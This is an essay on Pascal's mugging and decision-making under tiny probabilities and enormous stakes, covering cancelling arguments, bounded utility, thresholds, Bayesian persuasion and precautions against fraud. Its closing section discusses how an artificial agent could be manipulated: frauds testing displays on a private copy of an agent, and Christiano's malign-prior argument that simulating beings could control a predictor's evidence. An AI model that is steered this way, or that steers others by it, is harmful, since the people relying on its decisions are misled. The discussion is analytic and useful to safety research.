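Hiller and Hasan solve the problem by denying that paying makes the reward more probable. In their version of the story, a stranger steps into the alley and asks the mugger to imagine that Pascal declines the offer, and that another visitor from the Seventh Dimension then gives Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he declined. Pascal had never thought of this, but he can't call it impossible, and he sees no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's story. The mugger had tricked him by drawing his attention only to the remote possibilities that favor paying.

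Critics of Pascal's wager had long made a similar objection, that for every god who rewards belief there could be another who punishes it. *Pascal's Mugging* mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. Yudkowsky thinks the objection works against the wager because infinite rewards are all the same size, so people can easily say that they cancel. He doesn't expect finite rewards to cancel exactly, and with enough lives at stake, a tiny difference would outweigh everything else.

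To see how exact the balance must be, let a be the credence that paying will bring a reward of m days, and b the credence that refusing will. Pascal should pay if

(a − b) × m > c.

With Bostrom's numbers, a is 10⁻¹⁶ and m is 10¹⁸, so b has to be at least 99 per cent of a for Pascal to refuse. If the mugger promised 10³⁰ days, b could be smaller than a by at most one part in 100 trillion. Pascal would also keep his wallet if b were larger than a, but then, for a large enough m, he ought to sacrifice everything he owned to avoid giving a stranger 10 livres, which is no more sensible than paying.

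Readers of Yudkowsky's post argued about whether the mugger's threat gives a reason to pay him. One compared refusing him to typing QWERTYUIOP, which that reader doesn't avoid even though it might also cause an almost infinite amount of death and suffering in some world above ours. Someone replied that the mugger had said what he would do, and that people do what they say more often than chance would predict. A further reply was that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, and that if he is one, he began the conversation by lying to get money.

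Hiller and Hasan add that the mugger's request for a wallet is evidence against his powers, as the stranger's request for $100 was evidence against the stranger's. This is a good reason for a low credence in the mugger's powers, but it doesn't restore the balance between the possibility that he would use them to reward people who pay him and the possibility that he would reward people who don't. If the request makes his powers 1,000 times less probable, both possibilities become 1,000 times less probable, and he can make up for that by promising 1,000 times as much.

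Hiller and Hasan argue that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one side than from the other, not that the two sides are equal in some objective sense. They accept that if he had such a reason, perhaps he should take the offer. But having no reason to think two quantities differ doesn't give him a reason to think they agree to one part in 100 trillion.

A display of power makes it harder for possible beings with extraordinary powers that reward payment to cancel out those that reward refusal. Suppose the floating car makes both kinds of being 100 million times more probable. The difference between the two credences then grows by the same factor. With Bostrom's figures, a 1 per cent imbalance was worth one happy day before the display and is worth 100 million happy days afterwards. The cancelling reply is most convincing when the claimant has offered no evidence.

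Cancelling small probabilities against equal and opposite ones has one clear advantage over ignoring them. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal still counts the slight risk that his driving will make the climate worse, because he knows of no equal chance that staying at home would do so. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) describes a mugger who appeals to research on existential risk instead of magic. It is much less obvious that the possibilities in that case come in matching pairs, though Hiller and Hasan believe that at least some of them do.

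### A chain of attractive trades

The other replies change how much enormous values or tiny probabilities count. Beckstead and Thomas (2024) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any such change has an unpleasant consequence, because every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is at least one of reckless, timid or non-transitive, as they define these terms. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

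Tomi Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples. It would be timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shop, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a celebration party because you might win the lottery tomorrow.

In Beckstead and Thomas's main example, God visits a dying man and gives him a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. He can exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working. He can then keep exchanging, and each new ticket offers ten times as many years as the last and is 99.9 per cent as likely to work. Every exchange looks like an excellent deal. But after 50,000 of them, he holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has about two chances in 10²² of working, so he will almost certainly die that night.

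If every exchange was an improvement, and a series of improvements is itself an improvement, the last ticket is better than the first and the man was right to be reckless. If he should have stopped somewhere, at that point he should have turned down ten times as much life to avoid losing a thousandth of his chance, which is timid. The only other possibility is that every exchange was an improvement but the last ticket is worse than the first, which makes "better than" non-transitive. Bostrom's Pascal is reckless. A theory that lets him refuse whatever the mugger promises, even at a known and fixed probability, has to be timid or non-transitive.

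### A ceiling on value

Suppose that no amount of happiness could be worth more to Pascal than ten million ordinary happy days. At a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger's best possible promise is then worth a billionth of a day, and naming a bigger number doesn't help him. He could still persuade Pascal to pay by producing evidence that raised Pascal's credence above one in ten million. This seems right for the woman on the street, since she would have to consider what the stranger does but could ignore how large a number he names.

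The drawback is timidity. Suppose x years of life are worth x/(x + 1,000), which rises towards 1 without reaching it. The dying man would then make six exchanges and refuse the seventh, and few people would blame him. Ten million years are worth only about 0.09 per cent more to him than one million, and the seventh exchange takes away 0.1 per cent of his chance.

The same formula is much harder to accept for lives saved. Someone who used it would rather save a million people for certain than have a 99.9 per cent chance of saving ten million. If the ceiling applied to all the happiness in history, the value of rescuing somebody today would also depend on how many happy people had lived in the distant past. A ceiling is therefore easiest to defend for what a person wants for herself. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens other people, and anyone who thinks that each of them matters as much as the last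 needs another reply.

### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

Pascal could instead treat every probability below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of one in a quadrillion, he would ignore the mugger's promise, which he thinks has a one in ten quadrillion chance of coming true.

This threshold would do little to help the dying man. He would make 34,521 exchanges, until his chance of surviving the night was barely above one in a quadrillion, and then refuse the next one whatever it offered. A threshold of one in 1,000 would stop him much earlier, but people who ignored risks of that size would not wear seat belts on most journeys.

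Whether a possibility falls below the threshold also depends on how a person divides up what might happen. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, the mugger might be about to knock Pascal out. He could do it ten seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or ten seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on, and each exact time has a negligible chance. If Pascal ignores each one, he ignores a real danger. He could group them together as "the mugger hits me", but then he needs a rule for grouping, and the mugger could ask him to group the promise with every other way a powerful being might reward him.

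A reader of *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* called this kind of threshold a patch, because it replaces the usual decision theory with a different one that it neither states nor justifies. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), which Beckstead and Thomas's paradox prompted him to write, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that formal decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can do without it, as they did for almost all of history. This fairly describes what most people would do in the alley. But it leaves the woman to decide where "huge" begins, and an offer of two million dollars is surely not huge in this sense.

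Others are more sympathetic to recklessness. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality. A fanatic here is someone who would give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a vastly greater one. The debate continues, and two posts from October 2025 that link to *Pascal's Mugging* are about bounded utility functions and thresholds.

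### Being almost certain that he is lying

A person who wants to keep both unlimited value and ordinary expected utility can still insist that the mugger's promise is too improbable to be worth paying for. One reader of *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* would assign a probability of exactly zero to anyone being able to deliver unlimited value, because people who don't will lose their money. But no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so that reader could never come to believe it, whatever happened. Reducing the probability in proportion to the size of the promise is less rigid, but for large enough promises it leads to the same problem the woman in *Pascal's Muggle* had when the sky opened.

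The usual objection to this, as to the leverage penalty, is that it is wishful thinking, a belief chosen to avoid the consequences of its opposite. Yudkowsky worried about a similar fix, which gives a lower prior to any hypothesis that needs a great deal of computation. It would solve the mugging, but it may not be true. It would also be a reason to think that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, which would take less computation than real galaxies.

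A defender could say that everyone has to start from some prior that didn't come from evidence. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 99 times learns nothing about the next toss if she began by thinking every sequence of 100 tosses equally probable. People assume that simple patterns are more likely because they could learn nothing without some such assumption. Similarly, they might assume that nobody can hand out quadrillions of happy days, because they could plan nothing if they had to weigh every such story.

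The comparison helps the defender, but not enough. Many strange assumptions would also allow people to learn and plan, so usefulness doesn't single out this one. A preference for simple patterns also has a long record of successful predictions, whereas nobody can check whether the probability that a promise of 10³⁰ days will be kept is 10⁻²⁹, which would justify paying Pascal's price, or 10⁻³¹, which would not.

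### Who sets the prize

Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty because its rules fix the sums. A player who wrongly takes only the opaque box from a fraud loses at most $1,000, and the prize is $1 million, so a causal theorist should take only that box if she thinks the chance of the right kind of trick is greater than 1 in 1,000. The predictor can't lower that threshold by promising a larger prize, as Bostrom's mugger can do as often as he likes. If the predictor could say that the box might hold $1 billion, and she believed him as readily as before, the threshold would fall to 1 in a million.

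## Rules for acting when the claimant controls the evidence

A good reason for the woman to pay the stranger is also a reason to pay anyone who makes the same offer with the same evidence, so her decision amounts to a rule. Other people can find out about the rule and work out how to profit from it.

### What it costs to pay everyone

Suppose there are n frauds for every genuine being, and she pays c dollars to each claimant. For each genuine being she pays, she will pay n + 1 claimants on average. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit B from the genuine one satisfies

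B > (n + 1)c.

At $5 a time, with 10,000 frauds for each genuine being, the benefit has to be more than 10,001 × $5, or $50,005.

If n never changed, this would be the same condition as for a single choice, since each claimant has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being genuine. But a rule can change n, because more frauds will come once people know that she pays. The number of genuine beings probably won't rise, since they have little use for $5. If the number of frauds rises a hundredfold, the benefit has to be more than 1,000,001 × $5, or $5,000,005. Paying $5 for a promised million dollars was worthwhile before people knew about the rule, but it no longer is, even though the genuine being's offer hasn't changed.

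She could pay only claimants who pass a test. The table shows the benefit she needs if every genuine being and one in 100 frauds pass.

| Frauds per genuine being | Paying everyone $5 | Paying $5 only to those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50,005 | $505 |
| 1,000,000 | $5,000,005 | $50,005 |

The test makes up for the hundredfold rise only if the new frauds are no better at passing it than the old ones. They may be better, because they can practise for a test that everybody knows about.

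The number of frauds also depends on how much the claim costs them. Stories cost nothing to tell, so frauds will keep telling them as long as anyone pays. If it costs $10,000 to fake a floating car, nobody will do it for one woman's $100. But if 1,000 people in her town follow her rule, a fraud could collect $100,000 with the same equipment, so the display could be worth staging.

Refusing everyone avoids all this but means missing the occasional good offer. A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* remembered a television programme in which a man dressed as a tramp offered $20 to people on the street, and everyone ignored him. The reader admitted that people who can't or won't evaluate each case are safest rejecting whatever looks like a scam, but wondered what a sufficiently smart and attentive person could do. Someone replied that sufficiently smart and attentive scam artists would fool that person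 too.

### Evidence designed to persuade

The stranger decides what the woman sees. Economists have studied how much someone in his position can influence another person, even one who knows what he is doing. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and will convict if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result.

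If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge always acquits. If it always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three innocent ones in seven:

guilty and incriminated: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

innocent and incriminated: 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3.

Half the incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 per cent of all defendants are innocent and fully understands how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

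He can't do any better. Before she hears the result, the judge's expected posterior has to equal her prior. If p is her prior, t the credence at which she acts and x the probability that he persuades her, then x × t can't be more than p, so

x ≤ p/t.

In the example, the ratio is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a prosecutor who could lie about the result or hide part of it would do no better, because the judge would take his dishonesty into account.

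The judge gains nothing by listening to the prosecutor. She is right about the 40 per cent she acquits and half of the 60 per cent she convicts, so she is right 70 per cent of the time. She would be right just as often if she acquitted everybody. If she could design the investigation herself, she would choose one that always revealed the truth.

For the woman on the street, p was 10⁻¹² and t was 10⁻⁴, the break-even credence for paying $100 to get a million. If she is right about how displays come about, the probability that a stranger can persuade her with any display at all is at most

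10⁻¹² / 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

The floating car came very close to this limit. She had put her chance of seeing it at about one in 100 million, and seeing it brought her credence almost exactly to the break-even point. On average, she would have done just as well if she had kept walking without looking up.

Since t is the price divided by the prize, the stranger can raise the limit by promising a larger prize. A prize of $1 billion would lower t to 10⁻⁷ and raise the limit to 10⁻⁵. A prize of $100 trillion would lower t to 10⁻¹² and raise the limit to 1, so he wouldn't need to show her anything, which is how Pascal's mugging works.

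The woman can lower the limit again by being more cautious. If the judge insisted on a probability of 0.9, the prosecutor could get convictions at most a third of the time. Robertson finds that a prosecutor still benefits from persuasion when the judge is extremely averse to convicting innocent people, provided he doesn't underestimate how averse she is. A prosecutor who thinks 0.5 is enough, when the judge requires 0.6, will produce evidence that never convinces her. The woman therefore has a reason not to tell the stranger what it would take to persuade her.

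### When staging is more common than she thinks

The limit applies to people who "understand how information is generated" (Kamenica, 2019). Suppose the judge believes that the investigation incriminates three in seven innocent defendants, but the prosecutor has secretly arranged for it to incriminate all of them. The judge will convict every defendant, and 70 per cent of those convicted will be innocent.

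A mistaken prior does similar damage. If only 10 per cent of defendants were guilty, a judge who still thought it was 30 per cent would convict

0.1 + 0.9 × 3/7 = 0.49

of them, when the limit for a judge with the correct prior is 0.2. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study persuasion between people who start with different beliefs. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy. If they share a prior, no experiment she could run would make him work harder on average, but a difference between their priors can give her an opening.

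In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank sometimes issues an official report and sometimes whatever message a political leader wants, and the firm reading it can't tell which kind it is. The judge could be in the same position. If she knows that the prosecutor controls more than three reports in seven and always uses them to incriminate the defendant, then she knows that more than three in seven innocent defendants will be incriminated, so no report can persuade her to convict, even an honest one about a guilty man.

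The corresponding figure for the woman is about one stranger in 100 million. If more strangers than that can stage whatever an almighty being would do, no display should persuade her to pay $100 for a promised $1 million. If she thinks only one stranger in 100 million can do this, but one in a million can, she will pay every one of these frauds, and each promise she buys for $100 will be worth about $1.

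A person judging whether a display of power was staged will probably underestimate how often staging happens. The staged displays she has heard of are mostly ones that somebody exposed, and the best frauds are missing from the statistics because nobody detected them.

### Expecting to be fooled

If the prize is large, even someone who judges the probabilities correctly will be fooled most of the time. A person who acts at a credence of 0.001 should expect to be fooled 999 times in 1,000. If she pays $100 each time and the one genuine being gives her $1 million, she spends $100,000 and comes out $900,000 ahead. The 999 failures will look foolish afterwards, but they don't show that she was wrong to pay.

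But someone who has overestimated her chances will have much the same experience. Even if one claimant in 1,000 is genuine, she has about a 5 per cent chance of meeting 3,000 frauds in a row (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By then she will have spent $300,000 without knowing for certain whether her credence was too high. She should become suspicious sooner if claimants start arriving more often, since that suggests they have heard about her.

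### Refusing to follow a good argument

A claimant can also argue that the observer's prior is too low or that nobody could have faked what she saw, and he has probably had more practice at this than she has. Scott Alexander defends refusing to be persuaded in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, later reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex).

When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so stupid. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him just as thoroughly, and he changed his mind several more times. He stopped after reading other cranks, several of them nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky. Their theories couldn't all be true, since Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded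 that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

He describes this as correct Bayesian reasoning. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, the likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is 1, and he should keep his prior. He does this only for notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about. He thinks most people should do it much more often, because otherwise politicians and swindlers could argue them into anything. He has never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging, but he has also never met anyone who lives by it.

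One of his readers, a law student, found that nearly everybody involved in American eugenics had very good arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, who gave no reasons and whom the student considered wrong about almost everything else. The student admits that Butler may just have been lucky, and the same could be true of anyone admired for resisting arguments they couldn't answer.

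Alexander's method works better for the stranger's speeches than for the car. An eloquent fraud can explain himself as well as a genuine being can, so the woman may reasonably ignore the explanation. But she thought the floating car was 100 times more probable if he was genuine than if he was a fraud, so she would discard real evidence if she ignored it too. She can also use Alexander's way out. If ten strangers each lifted a car and claimed to be the only almighty being, at least nine would be wrong, and she would know that lifting a car was poor proof of the claim.

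### The person who can never find out

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky objects to a more extreme kind of suspicion. People who think their work might affect the whole future of humanity are told to count themselves among the many deluded people who believe they are important. Someone who accepts this can dismiss all later evidence, and every argument about it, as a further symptom of delusion. Yudkowsky calls her a "permanent Muggle". Her prior for being important may be only one in a million, which ordinary evidence could easily overcome, but she has found a reason to discount all of it. Yudkowsky adds that by the same reasoning she should doubt that she is a human being on Earth, since so few of the beings who might ever live would be in that position.

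Alexander accepts part of this. He thinks people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky. But he also thinks only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false, and he is glad a few of them exist.

The disagreement is partly about which evidence deluded people also have. Feeling certain doesn't help, because deluded people feel certain too. But if only one deluded person in 1,000 could produce a result that a stranger can check, such a result multiplies the odds by 1,000, and two independent results would raise prior odds of one in a million to about even. Refusing to count such results would be the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

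A person judging the claim can guard against both believing a fraud and dismissing a true claim by deciding beforehand what would change her mind. She should write this down and keep it private, because a fraud who reads the list will know what to fake. If she can't think of anything to list, she has ruled out the claim whatever the evidence.

### What the precautions are worth

She might put a test of arithmetic on that list. It is easy to check that 83 × 97 is 8,051, but harder to find the two factors from 8,051. If her computer multiplies two random 300-digit primes and erases them, recovering them from the product is far beyond any publicly known method on ordinary computers, yet anyone can check a proposed answer in a moment.

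A man with a crane would fail this test. The numbers are on paper, so a friend can repeat the multiplication the next day in case the woman only imagined that it worked. She also loses almost nothing by asking, since an almighty being could certainly pass. But a fraud who had tampered with her computer might have copied the primes before it erased them, somebody with a secret quantum computer might be able to find them, and a powerful deceiver could pass too. A correct answer shows that the stranger has access to the factors, but not that he will pay her.

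Waiting would help against drugs, accomplices and equipment that has to be removed afterwards. It could also lose her a genuine offer, but waiting can be worthwhile even if it loses her many of them. Suppose there are 10,000 frauds for each genuine being, each asking for $100 and promising $1,000,000. If she pays all 10,001, she spends $1,000,100 and gets back $1,000,000. Now suppose that waiting a week would expose or drive away 99% of the frauds, but half of the genuine beings would also withdraw their offers. She would then pay 100 frauds and, on average, half a genuine being, spending $10,050 and getting back $500,000. An almighty being has little reason to hurry, so pressure to decide immediately is some evidence of fraud.

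Other people can check what she can't, which matters most if her own senses or her wish to believe are misleading her. They have to be people she chose, because a fraud could provide a lawyer who is working with him. She could decide never to pay anyone who forbids her to ask for advice, and would then turn away a genuine being only if it insisted on secrecy. Outsiders can be too sceptical, as the scholars were about meteorites. Alexander describes how doctors ignore exciting new studies until reviews and institutions have vetted them, and thinks they are right to, because so many studies are wrong. This also delays the acceptance of true discoveries.

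Taking small steps first limits what she can lose, but a patient liar will keep small promises until the stakes are high enough. She can keep him from profiting by never risking more than he has already given her. If he has given her $50 so far, she risks at most $50, and if he disappears with it she is back where she started. A swindler who wants money can't gain from this however long he waits. A being that wants something other than money still could, because it may not mind losing money to get her into the habit of obeying.

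Taking small steps also doesn't protect her once the next step is irreversible. If she injures somebody else, repaying her would not undo the injury. For irreversible acts, she needs a much higher threshold or must decide in advance to refuse, as Locke refused to accept any miracle as support for an immoral message.

### Artificial agents and known rules

*Is Omega Impossible?* raises the fear that an AI would mistake a con man for a god. It argues that the AI should be clever enough to recognise a probable scam and then work out whether it could profit by going along. One reply was that nobody was proposing to build an AI that couldn't recognise a con man.

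Another commenter suggested a standing rule for playing against a human predictor: take one box whenever the payoff for doing so exceeds the payoff for failed two-boxing by some factor between 1.1 and 100. Having a rule that others can foresee helps when the predictor is honest, but it also lets a fraud work out how much he has to offer. An artificial agent is especially vulnerable because anyone with a copy of it can test displays on the copy in private until one works.

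Paul Christiano's 2016 argument concerns beings who exploit the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, a rule for setting priors that applies the complexity penalty to every possible computer program. An ideal predictor would forecast what comes next using all the programs that have reproduced its observations so far, weighted by that penalty.

Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A short program can describe a vast universe with simple laws. If that universe runs for long enough, beings with goals may evolve there and gradually take control of most of it. The program also has to specify an output channel, the part of its universe from which to read the data. The inhabitants could work this out and take control of likely channels. They could then reproduce everything a camera on Earth has recorded, for example, until the predictor relied on them for an important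 decision. At that point they could feed it whatever data suited them. A program that models the camera directly has to specify our universe and the camera's position in it, which may take more bits. The predictor could therefore give more weight to worlds whose inhabitants are shaping its evidence than to the ordinary world.

Christiano retold this as a story in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A civilisation discovers that its physics is a very simple program and spends a tiny fraction of its resources, a billion billion years of effort, on influencing whoever might be running it. It builds enormous structures and vast numbers of cameras but never learns whether any of them worked.

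His critic in that discussion argued that the civilisation couldn't know which features of its world the program reads out. With, say, 80 output instructions and three possibilities for each, there are 3⁸⁰ combinations, and nothing the inhabitants observe favours one over another, so they would do no better than chance, however intelligent they were. Christiano replied that they could ignore the many output rules that nobody could control and influence a large number of the others at once. They only have to do better than a camera whose makers weren't trying to influence anything.

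Cole Wyeth used to hold a different objection, that a good reasoner who concludes that simulators are probably shaping its evidence ought to take them seriously, and that doing so isn't a weakness anyone has exploited. He describes this view in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* and has since partly changed his mind. The blogger nostalgebraist wrote in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the argument had never made sense to him. One of his readers blamed the hypothetical for not explaining how anybody could access a prior that no computer can calculate.

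Any real machine would have to use an approximation, and a comment on Wyeth's post notes that the argument may or may not apply to one. It proposes considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. This limited version keeps many of the ideal version's useful properties, so people could use it to test Christiano's reasoning without imagining an impossible computer.
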